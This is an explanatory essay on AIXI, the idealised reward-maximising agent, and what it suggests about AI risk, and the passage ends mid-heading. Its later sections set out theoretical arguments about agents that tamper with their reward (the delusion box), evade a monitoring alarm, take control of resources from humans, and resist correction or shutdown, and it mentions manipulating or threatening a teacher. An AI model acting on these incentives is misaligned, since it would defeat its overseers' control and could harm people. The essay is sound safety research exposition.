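# AIXI as a Model of AI Risk, and What Ideal Agents Can Tell Us About Real Ones

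## How AIXI works

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect as much reward as it can in an unknown environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. With unlimited computing power, the agent treats every computer program as a possible explanation of what it has observed so far, gives shorter programs more credence than longer ones, and picks the action that brings the most reward on average across the explanations that still fit. Nobody can build it, because no computer could finish the calculation. AI safety researchers still study it because it exactly describes an extremely capable agent, so they can work out how such an agent would treat its off switch or the people in charge of it.

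AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it already knows the probabilities of everything that might follow from its actions, but is little help when the agent doesn't know them. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work provides a method for predicting a sequence of data without knowing in advance what produces it. In 2000, Hutter joined the two in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and called the result AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for Solomonoff's probabilities; "AIXI" is the same name spelled out. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a 500-page textbook on the subject.

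Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents AIXI as a statement of the problem that an intelligent agent has to solve, ignoring how much computation the solution would take. He argues that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but would not get a car through traffic, since nobody has written down exactly what the problem of driving is.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

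Time is divided into numbered cycles. In cycle k the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a robot, the action might be a motor command and the observation a camera image. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The environment is everything that turns the agent's past actions into its next percept, which can include the laws of physics, a chess opponent and the person who gives the reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent could get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. The agent has a lifetime of m cycles, and its only aim is to maximize the sum of its rewards over those cycles.

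In Hutter's formal version, the agent and environment are two computing machines connected by a pair of tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape and reads percepts from the other, and each machine has a working memory that the other cannot access. Without reward, the two machines would be interchangeable. Hutter says he included reward because people will be part of the environment and want to decide what counts as good.

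Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward by trial and error. Its theory usually assumes that the next percept depends only on the present state of the environment, and often that no mistake is permanent. AIXI needs neither assumption. Its "state" is the whole history, and since a history only grows, AIXI is never in the same state twice and cannot simply look up what happened last time. It has to predict the future using hypotheses about what kind of environment it is in, so its predictions depend heavily on which hypotheses it has and how much weight each one starts with.

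### Short programs and the universal prior

Solomonoff's choice of hypotheses was about as broad as it could be: all computer programs. To weigh them, fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, where programs are strings of bits and no complete program is the beginning of another. The length ℓ(p) of a program p is its number of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

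$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a million ones has low Kolmogorov complexity (K), because a very short program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines, but that constant can be large enough to matter. No algorithm can compute K for every string. One can keep finding shorter programs for a string without ever being sure that the latest is the shortest.

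The universal prior gives each program p the weight 2^−ℓ(p). Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. One way to picture this is to feed the machine fair coin flips in place of a program; the chance that the flips spell out p is exactly 2^−ℓ(p). The probability that the output begins with a string x is then the total weight of the programs that make it do so:

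$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\ge\; 2^{-K(x)}$$

The inequality holds because the shortest program for x contributes one of the terms in the sum. Most of what follows relies on this inequality.

These numbers are not quite probabilities. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. Their weight counts towards x but not towards x0 or x1, the two ways x could continue, so the chances of a 0 and of a 1 may add up to, say, 0.9 instead of 1. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that can lose weight like this. It satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), where an ordinary probability measure would have an equals sign.

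No algorithm can remove all the silent programs while keeping those that are merely slow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why this matters with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, moved to a larger class, the semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below. An algorithm can list that class, and the class contains a weighted mixture of all its members. Sterkenburg regards the missing probability as mainly a by-product of this move. Others have interpreted it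 as the probability that the world ends.

### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

Bayes' rule updates a prior in light of evidence. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what was observed, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. As Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS*, no evidence can raise the weight of a hypothesis that starts at zero. The universal prior avoids this problem by giving every program some weight. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with this prior, and each of its predictions is a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

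Suppose a process with true probabilities μ generates a sequence of bits, and suppose that some program can compute μ. Write K(μ) for the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + c$$

Here x with the subscript <t is the sequence before step t, E is the average over the sequences that μ could generate, and c is a constant. The sum adds up, over all steps, the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 0. Its average is finite, with an upper bound that grows in proportion to the complexity of μ. If μ takes 1,000 bits to specify, the bound is about 347, ignoring c. The predictor can then be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 steps on average, even though the sequence never ends. The bound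 does not determine when those steps occur, so a bad prediction is still possible after a long run of good ones, though rarer.

The proof is short when the sequence is deterministic, like the binary digits of π. If a is the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came, the squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. Summed over all steps, these bounds equal −½ times the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and that product is the probability that ξ gives to the whole sequence. By the inequality above, this probability is at least 2^−K, because the program that prints π is in the mixture with that weight. The total squared error is therefore at most ½ K ln 2.

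This argument requires only that the truth have a positive weight in the mixture, a point Sterkenburg emphasizes. Any weighting that leaves no hypothesis out gives a guarantee of the same form. The theorem is therefore no evidence that simple explanations are more often true, although people often present Solomonoff induction as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. The preference for short programs determines which truths AIXI can learn with few prediction errors.

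### From prediction to action

An agent that already knew μ would have no need of any of this. Hutter calls that agent AIμ. For each action available to it, AIμ computes the expected total reward under the true probabilities, on the understanding that it will go on choosing well afterwards, and it takes the action with the highest figure. AIXI makes the same calculation with the weighted programs in place of the truth. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line:

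$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for an environment that takes a sequence of actions and prints a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights 2^−ℓ(q) of all programs that reproduce both the percepts AIXI has received and one future it is considering. A program that contradicts the history contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by excluding such programs and has no separate training step. The square bracket holds the total reward in the imagined future, from the present cycle k to the final cycle m.

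The alternating maxima and sums are on the left. Each sum over o and r averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can make later actions depend on earlier percepts. A chess program that searches ahead alternates between its own best move and the opponent's best reply, whereas AIXI replaces the opponent's reply with a weighted average over everything that could happen. The "arg max" at the far left means that the formula returns the best action rather than its value. The weights need no rescaling, since dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

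### An example with two environments

Suppose that only two environments are possible, with programs of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, which become 8/9 and 1/9 when rescaled to sum to 1. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, while action B gives 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The expected reward is 0.6 for A and 8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 1, or about 0.56, for B, so the agent takes A.

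Now suppose that before choosing, the agent receives an observation that had probability 1/16 in the first environment and was certain in the second. Bayes' rule gives 8/9 × 1/16 = 1/18 for the first and 1/9 × 1 = 2/18 for the second, which normalize to 1/3 and 2/3. The first environment started out eight times as probable because its program is three bits shorter, but the observation favored the second by a factor of sixteen, or four bits, so the second is now twice as probable. B is now worth 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 1, about 0.83, and the agent takes it.

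The one-line formula can represent a probability of 1/16 even though every program in it is deterministic, because a random environment is equivalent to a set of deterministic programs, each with its own random bits written in. Here the first environment splits into sixteen programs of 2 + 4 = 6 bits. Each has weight 1/64, so together they have the old weight of 1/4. The observation eliminates fifteen of them. The remaining program has weight 1/64, compared with 1/32 for the second environment, so the ratio is one to two, as before.

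The same numbers show why the order of max and sum matters. Suppose the agent can find out whether the observation occurs before it chooses. The probability that it occurs is 1/18 + 2/18 = 1/6, and in that case B brings about 0.83. If it doesn't occur, the agent can rule out the second environment, and A brings 0.6. The average is about 0.64, against 0.6 for choosing without looking, so the agent would give up a little under 0.04 of reward for the chance to look first. This curiosity doesn't have to be programmed in. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as exploring in this way, gathering information when it expects this to increase its reward and stopping once it is certain enough.

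### Realizability, and the gap between AIXI and AIμ

The example assumed that one of the two environments was the real one. If the real one had instead been a third, in which B gives no reward, the agent would still have divided all its weight between the two wrong hypotheses after updating, and it would have chosen B, expecting a reward of 0.83. The realizability assumption rules this out by requiring that the true environment be among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive weight.

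AIXI's hypotheses include every program, so realizability means that some program can compute the environment's probabilities. Hutter makes no other assumption about the environment. This assumption is weak by the standards of statistics, but Sterkenburg insists that it is still an assumption, and one that is hard to evaluate because it comes close to the claim that nature is computable. Genewein and colleagues call that claim widely accepted, though disputed by some. They also note that realizability fails in a world that contains AIXI, because AIXI is not computable and so none of its programs describes such a world.

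Even where realizability holds, AIXI's behaviour is not guaranteed to converge to that of AIμ. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it experiences, but Hutter points out that to choose well, an agent also has to be right about the actions it did not take. He gives an example with two possible environments in which the first action determines all future reward. In one, action 1 leads to full reward forever and action 0 to none; in the other, it is the reverse. AIμ is given the true environment, so it picks the rewarded action. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must still pick an action, and either choice leaves it with no reward forever in one of the two. A guarantee like Solomonoff's, where the bound on total error depends only on the complexity of the true environment, is therefore impossible for agents that act.

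AIXI is optimal on average, in that its expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with the weights of the universal prior, is at least as high as any other agent's. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a formal definition of intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score on it because the score measures the quantity that AIXI maximises.

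### Why safety researchers took it up

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, argue that this definition of intelligence measures what matters for control. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with a much higher score will typically get its way. The highest-scoring agent is therefore natural to study for anyone worried about machines that outperform people. But the argument relies on an average over all computable worlds, which may have little to do with the actual world.

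AIXI's definition leaves almost nothing open. Once the machine U, the possible actions and percepts, the lifetime m and a rule for breaking ties are fixed, the formula determines what AIXI does after every possible history. Questions about its behaviour therefore have definite answers, which can sometimes be proved. Two people who disagree about whether "a superintelligent machine" would resist being switched off may never settle the question, because each may have a different machine in mind. A precise definition like AIXI's removes that ambiguity, so one of them can be shown to be wrong. Researchers can also change one part of the definition and work out the effect. Everitt and colleagues list extensions of this kind for agents that modify themselves, interfere with their own observations, make copies of themselves, or occupy a place in the physical world.

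Hutter had already set out many of the questions in 2012, with a thought experiment about a humanoid robot that has AIXI for a brain. Its reward depends partly on the state of its battery and body and partly on a human teacher, and its makers release it into society. Hutter asked whether it would copy itself, kill itself or care about anyone else. He thought copying likely if the copies served its goals, and suicide likely only if its upbringing had led it to expect a heaven of maximal reward. He also guessed, briefly, that the robot would probably not "take drugs", meaning hack its own reward system, because the habit would kill it and cut the reward short, and that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Both guesses are claims about what maximises a formula, so someone can check them.

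## Why a reward maximiser would take over its own reward

Hutter expected a robot controlled by AIXI to leave its own reward system alone, because tampering with it would kill the robot and cut the reward short. There is some precedent for this danger. In 1954 Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats kept pressing the button that stimulated them and forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" from this kind of brain stimulation. They also use the term "reward tampering" for gaining reward by interfering with the process that produces or delivers it.

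But an agent might be able to tamper without endangering itself. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analysed this idea mathematically.

### The delusion box

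A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the world at large, and a box between that world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program d for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the inner environment returned, and the agent receives the result:

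$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability P the argument needs. A real counterpart would be the hardware that delivers reward, which a capable agent might reprogram. Ring and Orseau then compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

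The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, maximises reward, and its reward is part of its input. It can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, a plan worth at least P per step on average. Suppose that honest work brings an average reward of r̄ if the box exists. Even if honest work would bring the full 1 in a world without a box, its expected value is at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

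$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 by doing its task as intended switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that earns 0.9 may not switch until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, faking it is worth 128 times as much, so the agent will try the box even if it assigns a probability of just under 1% to the box working. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input, so it programs the box to show something monotonous and predicts that.

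Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It does best by ruling out as many candidate environments as possible, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a display it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments", and use the word "proof" only where they have one. The knowledge-seeking agent is of little use for getting a job done, because it gathers information whether or not anyone needs it.

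The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves because they have to replace their observations. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace its reward, so it can still observe its surroundings, including the people there, and plan as well as before.

Aslanides demonstrated wireheading in AIXIJS, his browser-based collection of AIXI variants. A simplified version of AIXI searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile alters the agent so that every later percept brings the maximum reward. The agent plans six steps ahead, and once the second tile is within that range, it stops searching and goes straight there. It then has no reason to prefer one action over another, because every action brings the maximum reward. Aslanides put the second tile in the grid, and the agent could plan a route to it only because its model already predicted the tile's effect.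 The demonstration illustrates the argument but is not evidence about modern trained systems.

### Two explanations of the same reward

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent comes to believe in the box, and the deluded agent in their argument harms no one else. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne try to fill both gaps in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover that it can control its reward, and would then compete with people for the means to keep that control. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

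Their thought experiment assumes away a hard problem by supposing that a magic box correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why the designers don't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Nobody knows how to turn that instruction into a program that selects actions accordingly, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. So the agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

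Two hypotheses fit that experience perfectly. The world hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the signal hypothesis is that it equals the number in the camera's image. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly, so under Bayes' rule their relative weight stays the same as in the prior, however many rewards the agent receives.

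The agent could test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the world hypothesis. The agent would be right to conclude this, because the signal hypothesis describes the apparatus better, but the designers were hoping it would keep believing the world hypothesis, which is slightly false.

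Ordinary reinforcement-learning experiments cannot run such a test, because the simulator delivers the true reward whatever the agent does. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulator without this protection. Its agents can, for example, collect apples, and the current reward is stored in the world as the distance between two blocks, which the agents can push. Moving one block falsifies the reward until the next update, and moving the other falsifies it permanently. Kumar and colleagues describe the platform's design and leave extensive experiments for later work.

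### What a test is worth

Whether the agent bothers to test depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose it gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 10%. A test costs 1 unit of reward and settles the question. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can use that knowledge to gain an extra 0.2 per step over the next 100 steps. The expected gain is

$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 2$$

against a cost of 1, so the agent runs the test. It does so even though it thinks that the test will probably turn out to have been a waste.

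With the other numbers fixed, testing is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, or at any horizon above 50 steps if the probability stays at 10%. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would expect to gain just 0.1 from the test, so it would leave the camera alone. Even at a probability of one in a million, the test is worthwhile for an agent that expects to benefit for more than five million steps.

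### The six assumptions

Cohen restates the paper's assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and estimates how likely each one is to fail, deliberately leaning towards optimism. His estimates are for very advanced agents that plan over the long term and whose developers don't try to avoid the assumptions.

| | Assumption | Cohen's credence that it fails |
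|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent "will do at least human-level hypothesis generation" about its unknown environment | 10%, for at least 5% of agents |
| 2 | When it plans under uncertainty, it is "likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning" and to act on them rationally | 40%, for at least 40% of agents |
| 3 | It is "not likely to have a large inductive bias against" the signal hypothesis | 25%, for at least 35% of agents |
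| 4 | Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are possible, and their cost "is small according to both" | 30%, for at least 30% of agents |
| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, "it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space" | 15%, for at least 10% of agents |
| 6 | It is "likely to be able to beat a suboptimal agent in a game" that the advanced agent has some way of winning | 5%, for at least 1% of agents |

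AIXI satisfies assumption 1 by definition, since every program is one of its hypotheses. Other agents might do well without asking where reward comes from. Critics point out that people learn from rewards in the brain and mostly don't try to maximise them, and a later section discusses whether trained systems do. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the early rounds finding out what earns points, and "do whatever causes success" then means the same as "do whatever causes reward". He admits that an agent can win at chess without working out what causes reward. *General agents need world models* (2025) partly supports him by proving that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof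 covers only environments whose state the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't show what the agent uses the model for.

The best counterexample to assumption 2 is a pessimistic agent that Cohen himself designed. It gives extra weight to bad outcomes it cannot rule out, and it does not weigh information in the usual way. Cohen keeps the assumption because he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it, unless somebody deliberately builds one that doesn't.

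Assumption 3 concerns the prior, and the objection to it is that the signal hypothesis can be much more complex than its rival. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a very short hypothesis. The signal hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer on it and a memory cell that records who won. With a prior like AIXI's, a hypothesis 20 bits longer than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. Cohen accepts that the assumption fails for such an agent. He replies that an agent doing useful work in the world needs a model of computers and cameras anyway, so the signal hypothesis adds only a few more bits. A difference of about three bits corresponds to probabilities of 10% and 90%. His reply seems right for an agent that manages a business, but much less clear for one that only folds proteins.

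The designers could also try to make the signal hypothesis more complicated by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the agent can switch to a slightly longer hypothesis, in which the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He doesn't rule out that many such tricks together could make every version of the signal hypothesis too complex to be worth testing, and he would like someone to look into it.

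One objection to assumption 4 is that a test could lose the agent a lot of reward if people are watching. An agent that its operators catch covering the camera may lose all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Cohen answers that only the test that sacrifices the least reward matters, and that a very capable agent has an enormous number of plans to choose from. Anyone who claims that all of them would sacrifice a lot has to show it for the case at hand. This is a fair point about an agent acting freely in the world, but designers can try to make the assumption fail, for example by giving the agent a short horizon or having it stop learning.

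Physical security is relevant to Assumption 5 because a sealed room might provide the kind of argument that rules an achievement out. Cohen has proposed such a room and thinks it could work, but he doubts that many developers would make the effort to build one. He has less faith in monitoring. Suppose the operators never give a reward above 0.9 and install an alarm that goes off whenever the agent's model predicts a higher one. If the agent learns to avoid the alarm, it will seize control of the reward and give itself as much as it can without setting the alarm off.

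Assumption 6 is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". Cohen says he makes no claim about agents that are only as clever as Einstein. A reader who thinks machines will never outmanoeuvre humanity can accept the rest of the argument but conclude that it will never apply.

Cohen estimates a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every such agent. After adding other ways humanity might escape, he puts the chance of survival at 61% at most. Of those 61 points, 48 come from guesses about whether governments or smaller groups would stop dangerous systems, so the figure depends much more on politics than on the six assumptions.

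### From a secured signal to a contest over resources

Controlling the camera does not by itself hurt anybody. One of Cohen's interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that an agent clever enough to take over the world could more easily change a line of its own code and stop there. Cohen replied that an agent that did only this would expect its operators to shut it down the next day. Since the agent adds up its rewards over a long future, the value of controlling its reward signal depends on how long that control lasts.

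Once every step brings the maximum reward, the agent can increase its expected total only by making it more likely that the rewards will continue. In Cohen's example, it raises the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. At one reward per second, a million years contains about 3 × 10¹³ rewards. If failure means losing them all, the improvement is worth about 28 million units of reward. More energy and equipment can nearly always make the rewards a little safer, whether from the operators or from a comet. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the result, the agent would outcompete humans for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

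Cohen says it is unclear how to make the agent stop when more security isn't worth the effort, as people stop adding locks to a door when another lock isn't worth the money. If the designers subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, an agent that controls the apparatus delivering the reward can remove the penalty too. The argument's assumption of a long future is easier to challenge. Over 100 steps instead of a million years, the same reduction in risk is worth 0.00009 units, and almost any drawback would outweigh it.

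### Objectives meant to remove the incentive

All of this assumes that the agent maximises a reward it receives from outside. Several researchers have looked for an objective that would give it no reason to tamper. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy surveyed the existing ideas and judged the problem unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

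Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the agent's utility should depend on its model of the world instead of on its inputs. Such an agent learns a model from its observations and then evaluates the world the model describes. Programming a delusion box to show pleasant pictures would not raise its utility, because the model would still contain the unpleasant world behind the pictures. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares this agent to a person who judges a future by what they care about now, such as their health and the people around them.

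The method requires an accurate model. Hibbard doesn't regard this as a special weakness, since an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. The designers must also find the things they want the agent to value inside a model that the agent learned by itself. If the model consists of a few million unlabelled numbers, there is no obvious way to define even a simple goal such as "keep the patient healthy" in terms of them.

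Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about which utility function captures what its designers value. It starts with a prior over candidate utility functions and maximises expected utility. The agent could still rig the evidence by producing high rewards and concluding that its situation is good. They therefore allow an action only if the rewards the agent predicts will follow it match the rewards implied by its prior over utility functions.

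Suppose the agent considers two utility functions equally likely, and a certain state has utility 1 under one and 0 under the other. In that state, a reward that reflected the true utility function would be 1 with probability one half. The rule forbids any action that leads to the state and guarantees a reward of 1, because the probability of that reward would not match the agent's beliefs about utility. A permitted action may change the agent's beliefs about what is valuable, but the average change is zero, so the agent can't expect to benefit from trying to influence them. This assumes that the agent can tell which state the world is in and that its prior includes the right utility function.

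Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the information that goes into it. They analyse both cases with causal influence diagrams, which show the agent's decisions, the quantities it maximises and everything else as points, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a quantity it maximises. Such a path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the effect along it may be zero.

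*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends a principle called current-RF optimization to prevent tampering with the reward function. The agent judges every future by the reward function it has now. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, gaining one point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and the agent could rewrite the function so that rocks count as diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser would do so, since it could then push all four objects into the goal area and collect 4 points instead of 1. Under the current function, that same future scores 1 − 3 = −2, so an agent that follows the principle has no reason to rewrite the function.

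The agent could still show the function pictures of diamonds. This is the delusion box problem again, and Everitt and colleagues need a separate design principle for it. They say that the principles together can prevent both kinds of tampering from being useful to the agent, however capable it becomes. Everitt and colleagues assume that the diagram is correct, that somebody has supplied a well-designed reward process, and that the agent optimises the objective it was given.

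Cohen thinks this leaves the hard problem unsolved. He argues that if the designers give the agent a known reward function, the agent doesn't need to model that function as something it could change, so tampering with the function was never a danger for an agent that plans with a model. He sees tampering with the inputs as the real danger, and says the proposed remedy works only in a known environment, for which the designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. The two sides largely agree about what an agent with the right function and the right model would do, but disagree about whether anyone could supply them.

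An agent that judges every future by its present reward function may also resist correction. Suppose its users discover that the function is wrong and want to correct it. If the agent expects the corrected function to guide its later actions, those actions will pursue the wrong things by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such an update as reward tampering too. The incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its present function will always guide its actions.

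## Death, shutdown and self-modification

In 2008 the AI theorist Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents would resist being switched off, because surviving improves an agent's chance of reaching almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, and survival can help with one of them without helping the agent achieve its goals overall. Whether the agent would resist then depends on what its goals are and how it weighs them. AIXI has a single goal, so we can calculate whether it would resist, but only after deciding what shutdown means for an agent that is a formula.

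### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a definition in a by-product of the universal prior. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts may add up to less than one. After a history h and an action a, the probability missing from a hypothesis ν is

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

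where e runs over the possible percepts. Martin and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the agent dies. AIXI chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never comes, it never acts again.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent that maximises reward behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. This is because a future in which the percepts stop adds no more to the expected total reward than one in which every reward is 0. AIXI therefore treats death as worth 0, although its definition doesn't explicitly assign death a value.

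The agent's attitude to death depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and earns 0.5 at each. Staying on is worth 5 and shutdown is worth 0, so it stays on. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, staying on is worth −5 and shutdown is still worth 0, so the agent prefers shutdown. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift makes no difference when every option lasts equally long, because every total falls by the same amount, but here an agent that dies early avoids the remaining deductions.

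Martin and colleagues prove two results about AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment. With non-negative rewards, AIμ never takes an action that means certain immediate death, provided some other action has a positive value. It will still accept some chance of death if the expected reward is high enough. With negative rewards, it takes an action that means certain immediate death whenever one is available.

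Subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes the agent in the example indifferent to shutdown, but only while it expects to earn exactly 0.5 per step before the subtraction. If it finds a way to earn 0.9, staying on is worth 0.4 per step and it again prefers to stay on.

### Why a survivor stops believing in death

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience, which only ever includes survival. Suppose that in the true environment, μ, the agent dies with probability 0.1 at every step. AIXI's hypotheses also include a safe version of μ, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. Every percept is therefore only 0.9 times as likely under μ as under the safe version, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of μ against the safe version by 0.9. If the two start out equally probable, μ has only about half a percent of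 their combined weight after 50 steps. Even if the safe version's program is 20 bits longer, so that it starts with about a millionth of μ's weight, it overtakes μ after 132 steps.

Only the agent's own death could favour μ over its twin, and the agent cannot learn from dying. Watching operators switch off other machines doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict those observations equally well. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk is.

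That doesn't make AIXI believe it is immortal. In one of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. As long as AIXI doesn't jump, μ and its twin predict the same percepts. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless and can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

These results complicate a proposal by Martin and colleagues. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself and might do so as soon as it became competent enough, before improving itself into a superintelligence. The designers wouldn't have to specify a danger threshold that a clever agent could circumvent. But if an attempt failed, the agent would take its survival as evidence that such attempts don't kill it. If an attempt had a 90% chance of killing the agent under the deadly hypothesis and the agent survived, the odds of that hypothesis against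 its twin would fall by a factor of ten.

Martin and colleagues call the idea tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, since it needs a reasonably safe way to die. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) revisits the idea of giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, and warns that the system might make major changes to the world so that its shutdown plan, or a backup plan, could not fail. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims for a system with no incentive to prevent or cause shutdown. A shift in the reward scale can't reliably produce that balance, for the reason given above.

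### Missing probability as ignorance

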